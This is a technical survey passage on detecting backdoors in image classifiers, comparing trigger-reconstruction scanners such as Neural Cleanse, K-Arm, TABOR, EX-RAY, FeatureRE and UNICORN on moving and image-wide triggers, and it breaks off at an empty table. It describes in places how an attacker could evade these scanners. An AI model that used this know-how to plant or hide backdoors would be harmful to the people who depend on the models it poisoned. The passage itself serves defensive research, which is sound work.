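Salem and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored models for three datasets (handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10), and it flagged none of the models. Several had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. ABS, which boosts individual neurons to see whether one can force a particular answer, also found no backdoors in their CIFAR-10 models.

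The triggers in these models changed position and pattern, but the models also had a backdoor for every class. Salem and colleagues mention the changing triggers and the number of backdoors as likely reasons for the failure.

The number of backdoors alone would have been enough to make Neural Cleanse fail, because if all ten masks are small, none of them is unusual. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with fixed triggers, Neural Cleanse could handle backdoors in at most 3 of 10 digit classes, and it had difficulty once more than 8 of 43 traffic-sign classes had one. The search still reconstructed the right triggers, and only the comparison between classes failed, so a person looking at the triggers might have noticed a problem that the anomaly index missed.

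Neural Cleanse would probably also have missed fixed triggers if every class had one, so this test provides almost no evidence about the effect of moving the trigger. Salem and colleagues also trained models with a single target class, which would have been a better test, but they ran the scanners only on the models with a backdoor for every class.

The ABS result is slightly more informative, because ABS does not depend on one class standing out from the others. But ABS also misses simpler triggers. It examines the neurons that look most suspicious. In one model studied in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), ABS examined only the top ten, and the neuron responsible for the backdoor ranked 134th. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS could miss a small fixed trigger when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data.

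### How often Neural Cleanse misses a fixed trigger

When Neural Cleanse misses a moving trigger, this is evidence that movement hinders detection only if it would have found the same trigger in a fixed place. Several studies show that it often misses fixed triggers too.

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on triggers that should have been easy to detect. Each was a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image, always appeared in the same corner, and worked on images of every class. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, making eight pairs. The backdoors succeeded more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one pair, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two pairs and neither version in the other five. In total, it detected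 three of the eight backdoored networks and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones.

The difference in anomaly index between clean and backdoored versions shrank as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because deeper networks extract more abstract features, which make the trigger harder to reconstruct. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse missed a backdoor in a deep network, the 50-layer ResNet50, and attributes this to the method's instability when a trigger's size, shape or pattern varies.

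Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3-pixel picture of an apple as the trigger. Neural Cleanse often returned a pattern that barely resembled the apple but still changed the network's answers. For the clean class "airplane", it produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the network choose that class. Such natural triggers hurt detection because they give clean classes small masks too, so the backdoored class's mask stands out less.

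Lukas and Kerschbaum address this by comparing the suspect network with a repaired copy. They retrain the copy on a small set of trusted images, using a method meant to remove any backdoor while changing the network as little as possible. Then they search for a trigger that changes the suspect network's answers but leaves the copy's answers correct. A natural trigger should affect both networks, so the search is less likely to settle on one. They base the suspicion score on how much the trigger's effect differs between the two networks, rather than on the size of the mask.

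This version outperformed Neural Cleanse on the apple trigger however many images the attacker had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, however, its AUROC was still only 0.80 with 20 poisoned images, even though the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, its AUROC was 0.97 for a similar trigger. Like Wang and colleagues' results with large triggers, this suggests that backdoors may be easier to detect in networks with many classes, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

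### Better searches for triggers that move

TrojAI, the US research programme behind Reese and colleagues' report, also ran a competition in which teams scanned thousands of models for backdoors. The competition's image models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and many of the triggers were small coloured polygons on the sign.

It is not entirely clear how much these triggers moved. In the first round, according to NIST's *image classification jun2020*, the polygon had a specific location on the sign, but the viewing angle and cropping of the image varied. For the next round, NIST's *image classification aug2020* describes polygons pasted onto the sign and photo filters that alter the whole image. Tao and colleagues, who worked with models from rounds two to four, report that the competition randomised the trigger's location. The polygons therefore moved around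 the image to some degree but stayed on the sign.

Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, with its time-saving shortcut, had an average accuracy of 58% in classifying models from the first four rounds as backdoored or clean. ABS averaged 69%.

One cause was the shortcut that Shen and colleagues took in the second round, where a scanner had ten minutes per model. They ran ten steps of the search for each class and continued only with the five classes that had the smallest masks. In one model with 14 classes, the mask for the backdoored class was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so the shortcut discarded that class.

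K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' own scanner, begins with two short rounds of searching for every class. After that, it usually gives the next round to the class whose mask is shrinking fastest, but it sometimes picks another at random. Masks for clean classes tend to stop shrinking, so a backdoored class whose mask starts out larger can catch up. In one model, the backdoored class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm still found the backdoor.

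K-Arm also tries to rule out natural triggers. In one clean model, a small patch resembling the central symbol of one traffic sign made the network mistake a similar sign for that one. Neural Cleanse and ABS both flagged this as a backdoor. K-Arm checks whether an equally small patch works in the opposite direction. One usually does if the two signs are similar, but a planted trigger that turns sign A into sign B rarely comes with an equally small one that turns B into A. An attacker who knew about the check could perhaps evade it by planting a backdoor in each direction.

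With these changes, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. K-Arm still searches for a single mask and a single pattern, and it was tested on the same competition triggers on which Neural Cleanse had scored 58%. This is the strongest evidence that this kind of search can work when the trigger moves, at least if the movement is limited. Much of the method's apparent weakness came from searching the wrong classes and mistaking natural triggers for planted ones.

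Tao and colleagues improved the search within each class. They trace many of its failures to multiplying the mask by the pattern. Where the mask is 0.01, changing the pattern's colour by 100 changes the pixel by only 1, so the search barely corrects the colour. Where the colour is wrong, strengthening the mask does not help, so the mask stays weak. A pixel that belongs in the trigger can get stuck this way, while the search produces faint changes spread over much of the image.

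In a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse searched for a natural trigger that would make the network classify planes as dogs. It found one that changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked 66% of the time. Many of the changes were faint, but removing the faint ones made the trigger fail. Tao and colleagues' method found a trigger that changed only 39 pixels and worked 83% of the time.

Their method uses two adjustable numbers per pixel instead of a mask, one that brightens the pixel and one that darkens it, and penalizes changes to pixels. Each number passes through an S-shaped curve. The curve's flat ends let a pixel stay unchanged or change a lot, while the slope between them discourages faint changes. The search can also bring back a pixel it dropped earlier.

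On 300 TrojAI models with polygon triggers or no trigger, using this search in K-Arm raised its accuracy by two percentage points. The reconstructed triggers were also smaller. In one example, the trigger covered 86 pixels, compared with 381 for Neural Cleanse. The modest gain in accuracy suggests that K-Arm's choice of classes had already solved most of the problem for these polygons.

The new search made more difference for a full-input trigger. Tao and colleagues downloaded four networks whose trigger was a slight warp of the whole image, which no single pattern can reproduce. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, so it flagged none. The new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the threshold. The networks had apparently learned to respond to small features that the warp creates, such as curly lines, which a compact pattern could imitate. However,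 four backdoored networks are a small sample, and the comparison gives no false-alarm rate for clean networks.

Newer work has added to this kind of search more than replaced it. In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues still count trigger reconstruction among the main approaches to scanning a model.

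## Adding assumptions about a trigger's size, shape and place

Neural Cleanse penalises only the size of the mask, and many candidates it finds are natural triggers or faint, scattered changes unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

A scanner can discard many false candidates by assuming that real triggers are, for example, small, in one piece or away from the main object, but it may then miss a trigger that breaks the assumption. A moving trigger often satisfies such an assumption in at least one of its positions, which is enough for a scanner to find it, but a trigger spread across the image may not satisfy it at all.

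### Penalties on large and scattered masks

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked at the false triggers that this kind of search finds in traffic-sign networks. Many were very large or consisted of scattered specks, so TABOR adds penalties for both to the total that the search minimises.

The size penalty adds up the mask values, as Neural Cleanse does, and includes a second term based on their squares. The scatter penalty compares each mask value with its neighbours to the right and below:

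s(M) = Σ (M[i,j] − M[i,j+1])² + Σ (M[i,j] − M[i+1,j])²

Here M[i,j] is the mask value in row i and column j. Inside a solid patch, neighbouring values are equal and add nothing, so only the patch's edges count. A full-strength 3×3 square in the middle of an image has 12 pixel edges where a 1 meets a 0, so it scores 12. Nine separate pixels have the same mask size but score 36.

In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) penalise separate pieces more directly, using a method that Reese and colleagues call TopoTrigger. The mask can be pictured as a landscape under water, with each value as a height. As the water drains, each peak appears as an island, and two islands join when the water falls to the highest pass between them. The height of the lower peak above that pass measures how distinct its piece is. The penalty is the sum of the squares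 of these heights for every peak except the most prominent one.

Suppose a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 with a pass at 0.2 between them. The second peak stands 0.4 above the pass, so the penalty is 0.16. The search can reduce the penalty by flattening the second peak, which removes the extra piece, or by raising the pass, which merges it with the main piece. The main piece can have any shape and size.

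Applying the formulas to some hypothetical masks on a 32×32 image shows how the penalties differ:

| Mask | Size | Scatter penalty | Topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 square in a corner | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| One 3×3 square in the middle | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Two half-strength 3×3 squares near the middle | 9 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Four 3×3 squares, one in each corner | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| Whole image at 10% strength | 102.4 | 0 | 0 |

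The third row matters for triggers that move, because the search can get stuck with several faint squares. TABOR's scatter penalty makes this slightly worse. The penalty is 6 for two half-strength squares but 12 for one full-strength square, because halving the mask values divides the squared differences by four. The topological penalty, by contrast, favours the single square.

If the network needs every piece of a multi-part trigger, both penalties push the search away from the true trigger. Neither penalizes an even blend over the whole image, because the blend has no edges and only one piece, but the size penalty does.

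Hu and colleagues also run the search three times and reward each new trigger for differing from the earlier ones. They do this because their search pushes images out of their correct class without a set target class, so a single run may end in a class other than the backdoor's target. With a position-variant trigger, the same square in a new place would count as a different trigger. The three runs could then return the same trigger in three places, which would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but they do not report whether this happened.

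### The assumption that triggers sit in a corner

Guo and colleagues consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of the image. They argue that a trigger in the middle is more likely to cover something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, and so affect how a person reads the image.

TABOR blanks out the pixels under the mask and adds a penalty if the network then misclassifies the original object, rather than measuring the mask's distance to the corner. The penalty is large for a mask over the centre of a stop sign and almost zero for one over the sky.

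A fourth penalty applies if the trigger does not produce the attacker's answer on an otherwise blank image. It is meant to trim useless pixels around the real trigger, but it could also penalize some real triggers. If a backdoor only turns 4s into 5s, for example, the trigger may do nothing on a blank image, which contains no 4.

After the search, TABOR applies the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse but replaces the mask size with a broader score:

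score = log(size) + log(scatter) − log(a) − log(b) − log(c)

Size and scatter are scaled between 0 and 1. The other three quantities are success rates: a is the share of stamped images that change class, b is the share the network classifies correctly once the trigger is blanked out, and c is the success rate when the network is given only the most important part of the stamped image. An unusually low score is suspicious.

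The corner assumption does little harm when a trigger works everywhere, because some of its positions are in a corner or over the background, but the assumption can exclude a trigger that works only on the object. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019) give glasses on a face and the sticker on a stop sign in *BadNets* as counterexamples.

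### TABOR's results for different positions, sizes and shapes

Guo and colleagues compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on 40 backdoored networks. Half classified German traffic signs at 32×32 pixels, and half classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes at 224×224. The trigger was either a square in the top-left or bottom-right corner, or a Firefox logo in the top-right or bottom-left corner. Each trigger came in five sizes, from 6 to 14 pixels wide on the traffic signs and from 20 to 100 on the photographs.

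Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly determined whether a backdoor was present in every case, while Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoors and raised a false alarm on a clean network. But they counted a backdoored network as a success even when TABOR also marked classes that were not targets, as it typically did. The comparison includes only one clean network per dataset, far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

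They also measured how well each reconstructed trigger overlapped the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the reconstruction that lies on the real trigger and the share of the real trigger that the reconstruction covers. Their results for the traffic signs average 0.64 for TABOR and 0.45 for Neural Cleanse.

The trigger's shape made more difference than which corner it was in. On the traffic signs, TABOR averaged 0.73 for squares in the top left and 0.82 for squares in the bottom right, compared with 0.48 and 0.53 for the logo in its two corners. On the ImageNet photographs, it averaged 0.64 for squares and 0.21 for logos. Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 13.5% of the real trigger's area on those photographs. In its worst case, TABOR recovered only 1.1% of a 20-pixel logo, so if it flagged that network, finding the logo is very unlikely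 to be the reason.

In these tests, each network's trigger was fixed in one exact place, and that place varied only between networks. The tests therefore check whether a scanner works equally well for triggers in different corners, but they do not cover moving triggers, where a single network responds to the trigger in many places.

In describing these results, Guo and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse fails when a trigger's size, shape and location vary, and Hu and colleagues repeat this as a general weakness. A reader could easily misread this as a claim that Neural Cleanse cannot find a trigger that moves.

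In a smaller experiment closer to the problem of movement, Guo and colleagues planted two different triggers for the same class in a single network. TABOR and Neural Cleanse each found only one of them, which is enough to flag the network. After they retrained each network to ignore the first trigger, TABOR found the second in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet one. Similarly, Wang and colleagues needed one search to detect a square trigger that worked in nine places, but three to remove it.

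### Choosing the place and searching only for the pattern

Xiang and colleagues used the trigger's movement to help the defender. They considered attackers who want their poisoned photographs to look natural and so might use a rainbow in the sky as the trigger. The right place for the rainbow varies between photographs, so the network learns to recognise it wherever it appears. In eight of their nine attacks, they tested the trigger at random positions, and it succeeded between 84.0% and 99.3% of the time. In the ninth, they placed the trigger, a pair of sunglasses, on faces by hand.

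If a trigger works almost anywhere, the defender can choose where to look for it. Their detector does this in five steps:

1. Take a pair of classes, one as the source and one as the target.
2. Put an opaque square in the top-left corner of the clean images from the source class, and adjust only its colours to make the network choose the target class.
3. Record the share of images that change to the target class. Xiang and colleagues call this the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.
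4. Repeat with squares of several widths, from 8% to 22% of the image's width, and average the results. On a 32×32 image these squares are 3 to 7 pixels wide.
5. Do this for every pair of classes, and flag the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

Because the mask never changes, the search stays at one position. The square can also be smaller than the trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues cropped their nine triggers to 64% of the original size, seven still worked more than 60% of the time.

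This method requires more searches. A network with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so testing five widths takes 450 searches, compared with ten for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with thousands of classes would need a faster version.

They tested the detector on nine backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups perfectly, and the highest-scoring pair was always the one the attacker had used. The choice of corner did not seem to matter. In the one attack where they tried all four, each gave a clear gap between the backdoored network and the clean one.

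These results are good for triggers that actually move, though nine attacks is few and the range of thresholds comes from the same networks. Neural Cleanse flagged only two of the nine, but the comparison is unfair because each backdoor affected images from a single source class. Xiang and colleagues say they did not expect the method to succeed.

Two of the triggers had separate parts: a bug with a butterfly, and a scattering of bullet holes. Searching for a single square detected both, presumably because the networks responded to just part of each pattern. A network that responds only to a hat and a bow tie together would be harder to detect, unless the search could fit enough of both into one square.

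The detector is also likely to miss position-dependent triggers. Xiang and colleagues trained one network with the butterfly always in the bottom-left corner. The trigger worked 99.7% of the time there, 47.8% one row higher, 14.4% one column to the right and 4.1% at random positions, so a square in the top-left corner would probably reveal nothing. They did not run their detector on this network, arguing that such an attack is too fragile to be attractive. That argument holds for a physical object in front of a camera, but not for an attacker who edits image files and can put the butterfly in exactly the right place every time.

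The method also needs enough clean images. Xiang and colleagues used 200 per class for most of their attacks. In a test with smaller sets, they found a clear gap between the clean and backdoored networks with more than ten images per class. With fewer, the search could often find colours that fooled the clean network on every image. The square must also be smaller than the objects in the pictures, because otherwise the search may draw the target object inside it, which is a natural trigger.

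### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) first boosts individual neurons to find the classes that an attacker may have targeted. This step needs no trigger, so it assumes nothing about where the trigger is. ABS then tries to reconstruct triggers for the most suspicious classes and discards any that exceed a size limit.

The size limit is hard to set. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues found that raising the limit let ABS catch more backdoored networks but also made it flag more clean ones, because larger patches include more natural triggers.

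Their own method, EX-RAY, checks the triggers that ABS or another scanner has found. It assumes that a natural trigger contains features of the target class, while a planted one usually does not. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, for example, ABS found a trigger for the class "deer" that resembled antlers. In a backdoored one, it found a trigger for "airplane" that resembled part of a triangular sign, which has nothing to do with airplanes.

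Most reconstructed triggers look like noise, so EX-RAY makes the comparison inside the network. A layer of an image classifier produces many feature maps, each recording where one feature appears in the image. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of maps that separates the source class from the target class, so that swapping those maps between a source image and a target image also swaps the network's predictions. It then finds the smallest set that separates source images with the trigger from the same images without it.

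If M1 and M2 are the two sets, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural when

Σ min(M1, M2) > 0.8 × min(Σ M1, Σ M2)

Suppose ten maps separate the two classes and five separate the images with and without the trigger. If all five are among the ten, the overlap is 5, which exceeds 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the trigger counts as natural. If only one is, the overlap is 1 and the trigger looks planted. EX-RAY also checks whether each set of maps can separate what the other set separates, because the search may return different sets that work equally well.

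The swap has to work in both directions because a natural trigger can hide features of the source class instead of adding features of the target class. A one-way comparison would misclassify such a trigger as planted. On the polygon triggers from the second TrojAI round, the two one-way versions were 83.3% and 82.4% accurate, compared with 88.3% for the full method.

EX-RAY swaps whole feature maps, so its design doesn't favor triggers in any particular position, but it can only assess triggers that another scanner has already found. An attacker can also try to make a planted trigger resemble the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this by using part of a photograph of a dog as the trigger for the class "dog". EX-RAY detected all ten backdoored networks when the piece covered 80 or 120 pixels, eight at 160 pixels and five at 200. But the 200-pixel piece also made clean networks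 classify 70% of images as "dog", so the attacker would gain little by planting a backdoor.

### Where TrojAI placed its triggers

The largest tests of these methods use the networks from the TrojAI competition. Its polygon triggers stayed on the traffic sign but moved around the image with it. According to NIST, the software in round two also rotated the image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 10%.

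Round three consisted of 1,008 networks trained on synthetic traffic signs, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*. Hu and colleagues say it kept the same design but added adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to fool it. This makes small accidental weaknesses rarer. Liu, Shen and colleagues say the organisers did this to suppress natural triggers, which had caused trouble for most teams in round two.

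Round four used another 1,008 adversarially trained networks, listed in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The organisers announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) that a network could now have several triggers and that a trigger might work only under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues list spatial, spectral and class conditions. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain that some triggers worked only at a specific position on the sign.

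Round four introduced position-dependent triggers, which work only at a particular place on the sign, but their location in the image still varies with the sign's. A search with a single fixed mask has to find one location that works for all of its clean images.

### Results on the TrojAI polygons

Liu, Shen and colleagues ran ABS with and without EX-RAY on the training sets from three rounds. These are the results for polygon triggers:

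| Round | Method | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ABS | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| 2 | ABS with EX-RAY | 198 of 276 (72%) | 19 of 552 (3%) |
| 3 | ABS | 235 of 252 (93%) | 208 of 504 (41%) |
| 3 | ABS with EX-RAY | 200 of 252 (79%) | 46 of 504 (9%) |
| 4 | ABS | 137 of 143 (96%) | 355 of 504 (70%) |
| 4 | ABS with EX-RAY | 105 of 143 (73%) | 53 of 504 (11%) |

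In round four, where ABS seems to do best, it flagged 96% of the backdoored networks but also 70% of the clean ones. If the backdoored networks were as prone to false triggers as the clean ones, ABS would have flagged about 101 of the 143 without finding any planted triggers. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that ABS can find position-dependent triggers.

EX-RAY's 73% is more informative, because at its false-alarm rate only about 15 of the 105 detections would be due to chance. This detection rate is close to the 72% from round two, so there is no sign that the new position conditions made polygons much harder to detect. But Liu, Shen and colleagues do not separate the position-dependent triggers from the rest, and adversarial training and other changes could have hidden an effect.

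Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms in round four to the smaller number of clean images. Scanners had 10 to 20 per class in the second and third rounds but only 2 to 5 in the fourth, and it is easier to find a patch that fools a network on three images than on twenty. Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect with their fixed square. Because the number of images changed between rounds, it is hard to use the competition's rounds to measure how a trigger's position affects detection.

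Accuracy in round four is also easy to misread because clean networks outnumber those with polygon triggers. A scanner that flagged nothing would be right 78% of the time, compared with 44% for ABS and 86% for ABS with EX-RAY.

The size limits in these tests were 900, 1,600 and 1,200 pixels for rounds two, three and four. Liu, Shen and colleagues chose them after studying the training networks used in these tests, which may have made the results look better than they should. However, EX-RAY also improved ABS on test networks that the organisers withheld, which included filter triggers as well as polygons. There it raised the AUROC of ABS from 0.736 to 0.892 in round two and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round four.

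NIST gives the size of the smallest polygons in round two as 2% of the image, and the 900-pixel limit is slightly less than that for a 224×224 image. ABS still flagged 92% of the networks with polygons. Some of those flags will have come from natural triggers, but the result fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. When that is the case, a method with a size limit can also detect backdoors with larger triggers.

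### How much the topological penalty helps

Hu and colleagues tested their method on rounds one to four, again with filters and polygons together. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for Neural Cleanse. TABOR fell from 0.71 in the first round to 0.50 and 0.52 in the last two, about what guessing would score. This may be because the polygons were on the signs, while TABOR penalises masks that cover the main object, or because many of the backdoors affected only one or two classes.

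Most of Hu and colleagues' advantage comes from a second network rather than from the topological penalty. They pass the reconstructed triggers to this network, which they have trained on other TrojAI networks already labelled clean or backdoored. Neural Cleanse and TABOR have no such training. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with the outlier test from Neural Cleanse, their AUROC in round four fell from 0.92 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse itself.

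Removing the topological penalty lowered the AUROC in round four from 0.92 to 0.89, while searching for one trigger instead of three lowered it to 0.85. The scores varied by about 0.06 between repeated splits of the data, so the first difference could be partly noise. The penalty did shorten the search from about 50 steps to about 30. The method's overall accuracy matched that of K-Arm, which needs no labelled networks.

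A user who wants to check one downloaded network may not have hundreds of similar labelled ones. With only 25, Hu and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.77. Their second network also takes the average position of the reconstructed mask as an input, so it could learn where the competition's triggers tend to appear. This might not help it detect triggers from a different source.

### Separate searches for triggers that cover the image

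About half of the triggers in round two were photo filters, such as a sepia tone, which change every pixel. A search for a small, compact patch cannot reconstruct them. TABOR uses only this kind of search, and in tests by Liu, Shen and colleagues it flagged at most 3 of 20 networks whose trigger was a second object or a reflection.

ABS and the method of Hu and colleagues both run a second search for filters. In ABS, this search looks for a simple transformation of the whole image. Hu and colleagues train a small network that takes a pixel's colour and position and returns a new colour, so it can represent a filter that varies across the image. They penalise complicated colour changes instead of large or scattered ones.

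A scanner that runs two searches can keep its assumptions about size and shape for patches without ruling out filters. But the second search also relies on assumptions. Hu and colleagues' small network calculates each new colour from a single pixel, so it cannot reproduce a warp, which takes colours from neighbouring pixels.

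## Reconstructing triggers spread across the image

When a trigger covers the whole picture, a search for a compact patch tends either to miss the backdoor or to flag clean networks almost as often. The developers of EX-RAY, which separates planted triggers from natural ones, showed this on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of trigger. A composite trigger mixes features of several classes, for example by putting two ordinary objects in one picture. A reflection trigger lays a faint second image over the photograph, as if someone had taken it through a window. They scanned 20 backdoored networks of each kind and 20 clean ones:

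| Scanner | Composite: detected | Composite: false alarms | Reflection: detected | Reflection: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Neural Cleanse | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

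In tests on reflection triggers, Neural Cleanse flagged as many clean networks as backdoored ones, so its warnings did not help tell them apart. K-Arm detected 18 backdoored networks but also raised 15 false alarms, so its detections mean little. TABOR missed almost all the backdoored networks, even though EX-RAY's developers gave it the threshold that worked best on these networks.

When EX-RAY replaced the size test as the last step of Neural Cleanse, detections of composite triggers rose from 7 to 14, with one more false alarm. Apparently, the search had found something useful in many networks with these triggers, but the size test had rejected it.

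ABS with EX-RAY also did fairly well on two kinds of trigger that no single pattern can reproduce. It was 82.5% accurate on WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, and 87.5% accurate on input-aware triggers, where a second network generates a different trigger for each image. Each test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks. For input-aware triggers, it detected 17 of the backdoored networks and raised 2 false alarms. The published counts for WaNet add up to 41 networks instead of 40, but 15 detections and 2 false alarms would give 82.5%.

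Its results on the TrojAI competition's photo filters were weaker. It flagged 74% of the backdoored networks in round two, 59% in round three and 67% in round four, with false-alarm rates between 6% and 9%. ABS alone flagged at least 84% in each round, but it also flagged more than half of the clean networks.

### Which full-input triggers defeat a single mask

Some full-input triggers are much easier to reconstruct than others. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured how often triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse worked on new images. The success rate was 92% for a patch, 91% for a blended picture and 90% for wavy stripes. It was only 64% to 74% for three photo filters, 62% for a warp and 56% for a reduction in colour levels.

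One mask and one pattern can describe the blend and stripe triggers, which combine every image with the same picture, but they can't describe a filter or a warp.

Neural Cleanse can detect even a blended trigger, although it looks for unusually small masks. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 60 networks whose trigger was random noise blended over the whole image at 20% strength. It flagged 59 of them and none of 60 clean networks. An exact reconstruction would need a mask of size 204.8 on a 32×32 image, so the search probably found a smaller, stronger trigger instead.

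The same scanner flagged only 34 of 60 networks with warp triggers, 9 of 60 with triggers that reduce the colour levels, and none of 60 with input-aware triggers. Newer methods for these triggers don't assume that the trigger is a small change to the pixels. Most assume instead that its effect on the signals inside the network is small or separable.

### FeatureRE: a mask over internal signals

If a backdoor works on every image, some of the network's internal signals must be able to force the output the attacker chose, whatever else the image contains. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* introduces FeatureRE, a scanner that searches for such signals and for a change to the image that produces them.

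FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. In a ResNet-18 that reads CIFAR-10 images, this layer produces 8,192 numbers. For each possible target answer t, the search minimises

loss(t, B((1 − m)\*a + m\*q))

Here a holds the internal signals from a clean image, and B is the rest of the network. The mask m selects which signals to replace, and q holds their new values. This is the stamping formula applied to internal signals instead of pixels.

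With no other limits, the search could pick values that no real image produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains a small network, F, that redraws whole images, and it sets q to the average signals from the redrawn images. The search has to respect three limits:

- The redrawn image must stay close to the original.
- The selected signals must be nearly the same for every redrawn image.
- The mask can cover at most 5% of the signals, or about 410 of the 8,192.

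FeatureRE flags the network if the replaced signals produce the answer t more than 80% of the time. F can tint or bend an image, so the trigger can look different on each image.

The tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 backdoored networks for each attack and 20 clean ones. FeatureRE detected all 20 networks with patches, 18 with filters, 18 with warps and 19 with input-aware triggers, and it flagged one clean network. TABOR detected 5 networks with filters, 3 with warps and 3 with input-aware triggers, and it flagged three clean networks. In smaller tests, FeatureRE detected all 10 networks with wavy stripes and flagged one of 10 clean networks. It also detected 4 of 5 ImageNet networks with an invisible trigger specific to each image, and flagged none of the 5 clean ones.

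FeatureRE needs about ten clean images per class, and its detection accuracy falls sharply with fewer. An attacker who knows the method can also train the network to mix the trigger's signals with ordinary ones. This cut FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%.

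None of these tests moved a patch around the image. The 8,192 signals still form a 4×4 grid of positions, so a patch that moves far enough activates different signals. F could avoid this problem by always drawing the patch in the same place, much as Neural Cleanse needs to find only one position that works.

### UNICORN: a description in which the trigger is small

A change can be large in one description of an image and small in another. Wavy stripes alter every pixel, but if the image is written as a sum of waves, adding the stripes changes the strength of only one wave. UNICORN tries to learn a description in which a small mask is enough:

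x' = Q((1 − m)\*P(x) + m\*p)

The network P translates the image x into the new description, and Q translates the result back into pixels. If P and Q leave their inputs unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping formula. UNICORN trains P and Q while it searches for the mask and the pattern.

Two networks this flexible could turn almost any image into almost anything, so the search has several limits. Translating a clean image into the new description and back must return nearly the same image. The mask can cover at most 10% of the new description, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The internal signals that the trigger produces must also force the target answer when the search combines them with signals from other images. In one type of network, the reconstructed triggers worked about 94% of the time with this last requirement and 65% without it, averaged over eight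 attacks.

Wang, Mei and colleagues reconstructed triggers for all eight attacks but reported detection results for only three. UNICORN flagged 19 of 20 networks with a patch, 20 of 20 with a colour filter and 18 of 20 with a warp. Neural Cleanse flagged 19, 2 and 8 of them, respectively. Each method also wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean networks. The patch was a yellow 3×3 square that always sat in the top-right corner, so this test doesn't cover moving triggers either.

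UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. More seriously, its settings may not carry over to other networks. When Xu and colleagues ran it with the default settings, it found a working "trigger" in every network, including the clean ones. After they adjusted its limits, it still flagged 20 of 60 clean networks. FeatureRE had the opposite problem, missing even ordinary patches until they loosened its default limits.

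### BTI-DBF: separating ordinary signals first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both search one target class at a time. BTI-DBF, which appeared in 2024, avoids this by first working out which internal signals the network needs for its correct answers. It searches for a mask m that minimises

loss(y, C(m\*a)) − loss(y, C((1 − m)\*a))

where y is the correct answer, a holds the internal signals and C is the network's final layer. The first term is small when the signals that the mask keeps lead to correct answers. Because of the minus sign, the search also benefits when the leftover signals lead to wrong ones.

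BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the kept signals stay the same and the leftover signals change as much as possible. If the leftover signals contain a backdoor, the model should give the attacker's answer for most of the altered images.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. The mask can minimise the total by keeping almost everything. In a network with a patch trigger, the mask's values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The final layer then received almost nothing from the leftover signals, so its predictions were close to random. The measured loss was 2.17, and random guessing among ten classes gives about 2.30. The wrong answers came from the lack of signal and were not evidence of a backdoor.

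They corrected this by adding a penalty on the size of the mask. The change made a large difference on ResNet-18, with 20 networks per row:

| Networks | Flagged by original BTI-DBF | Flagged with the mask penalty |
|---|---|---|
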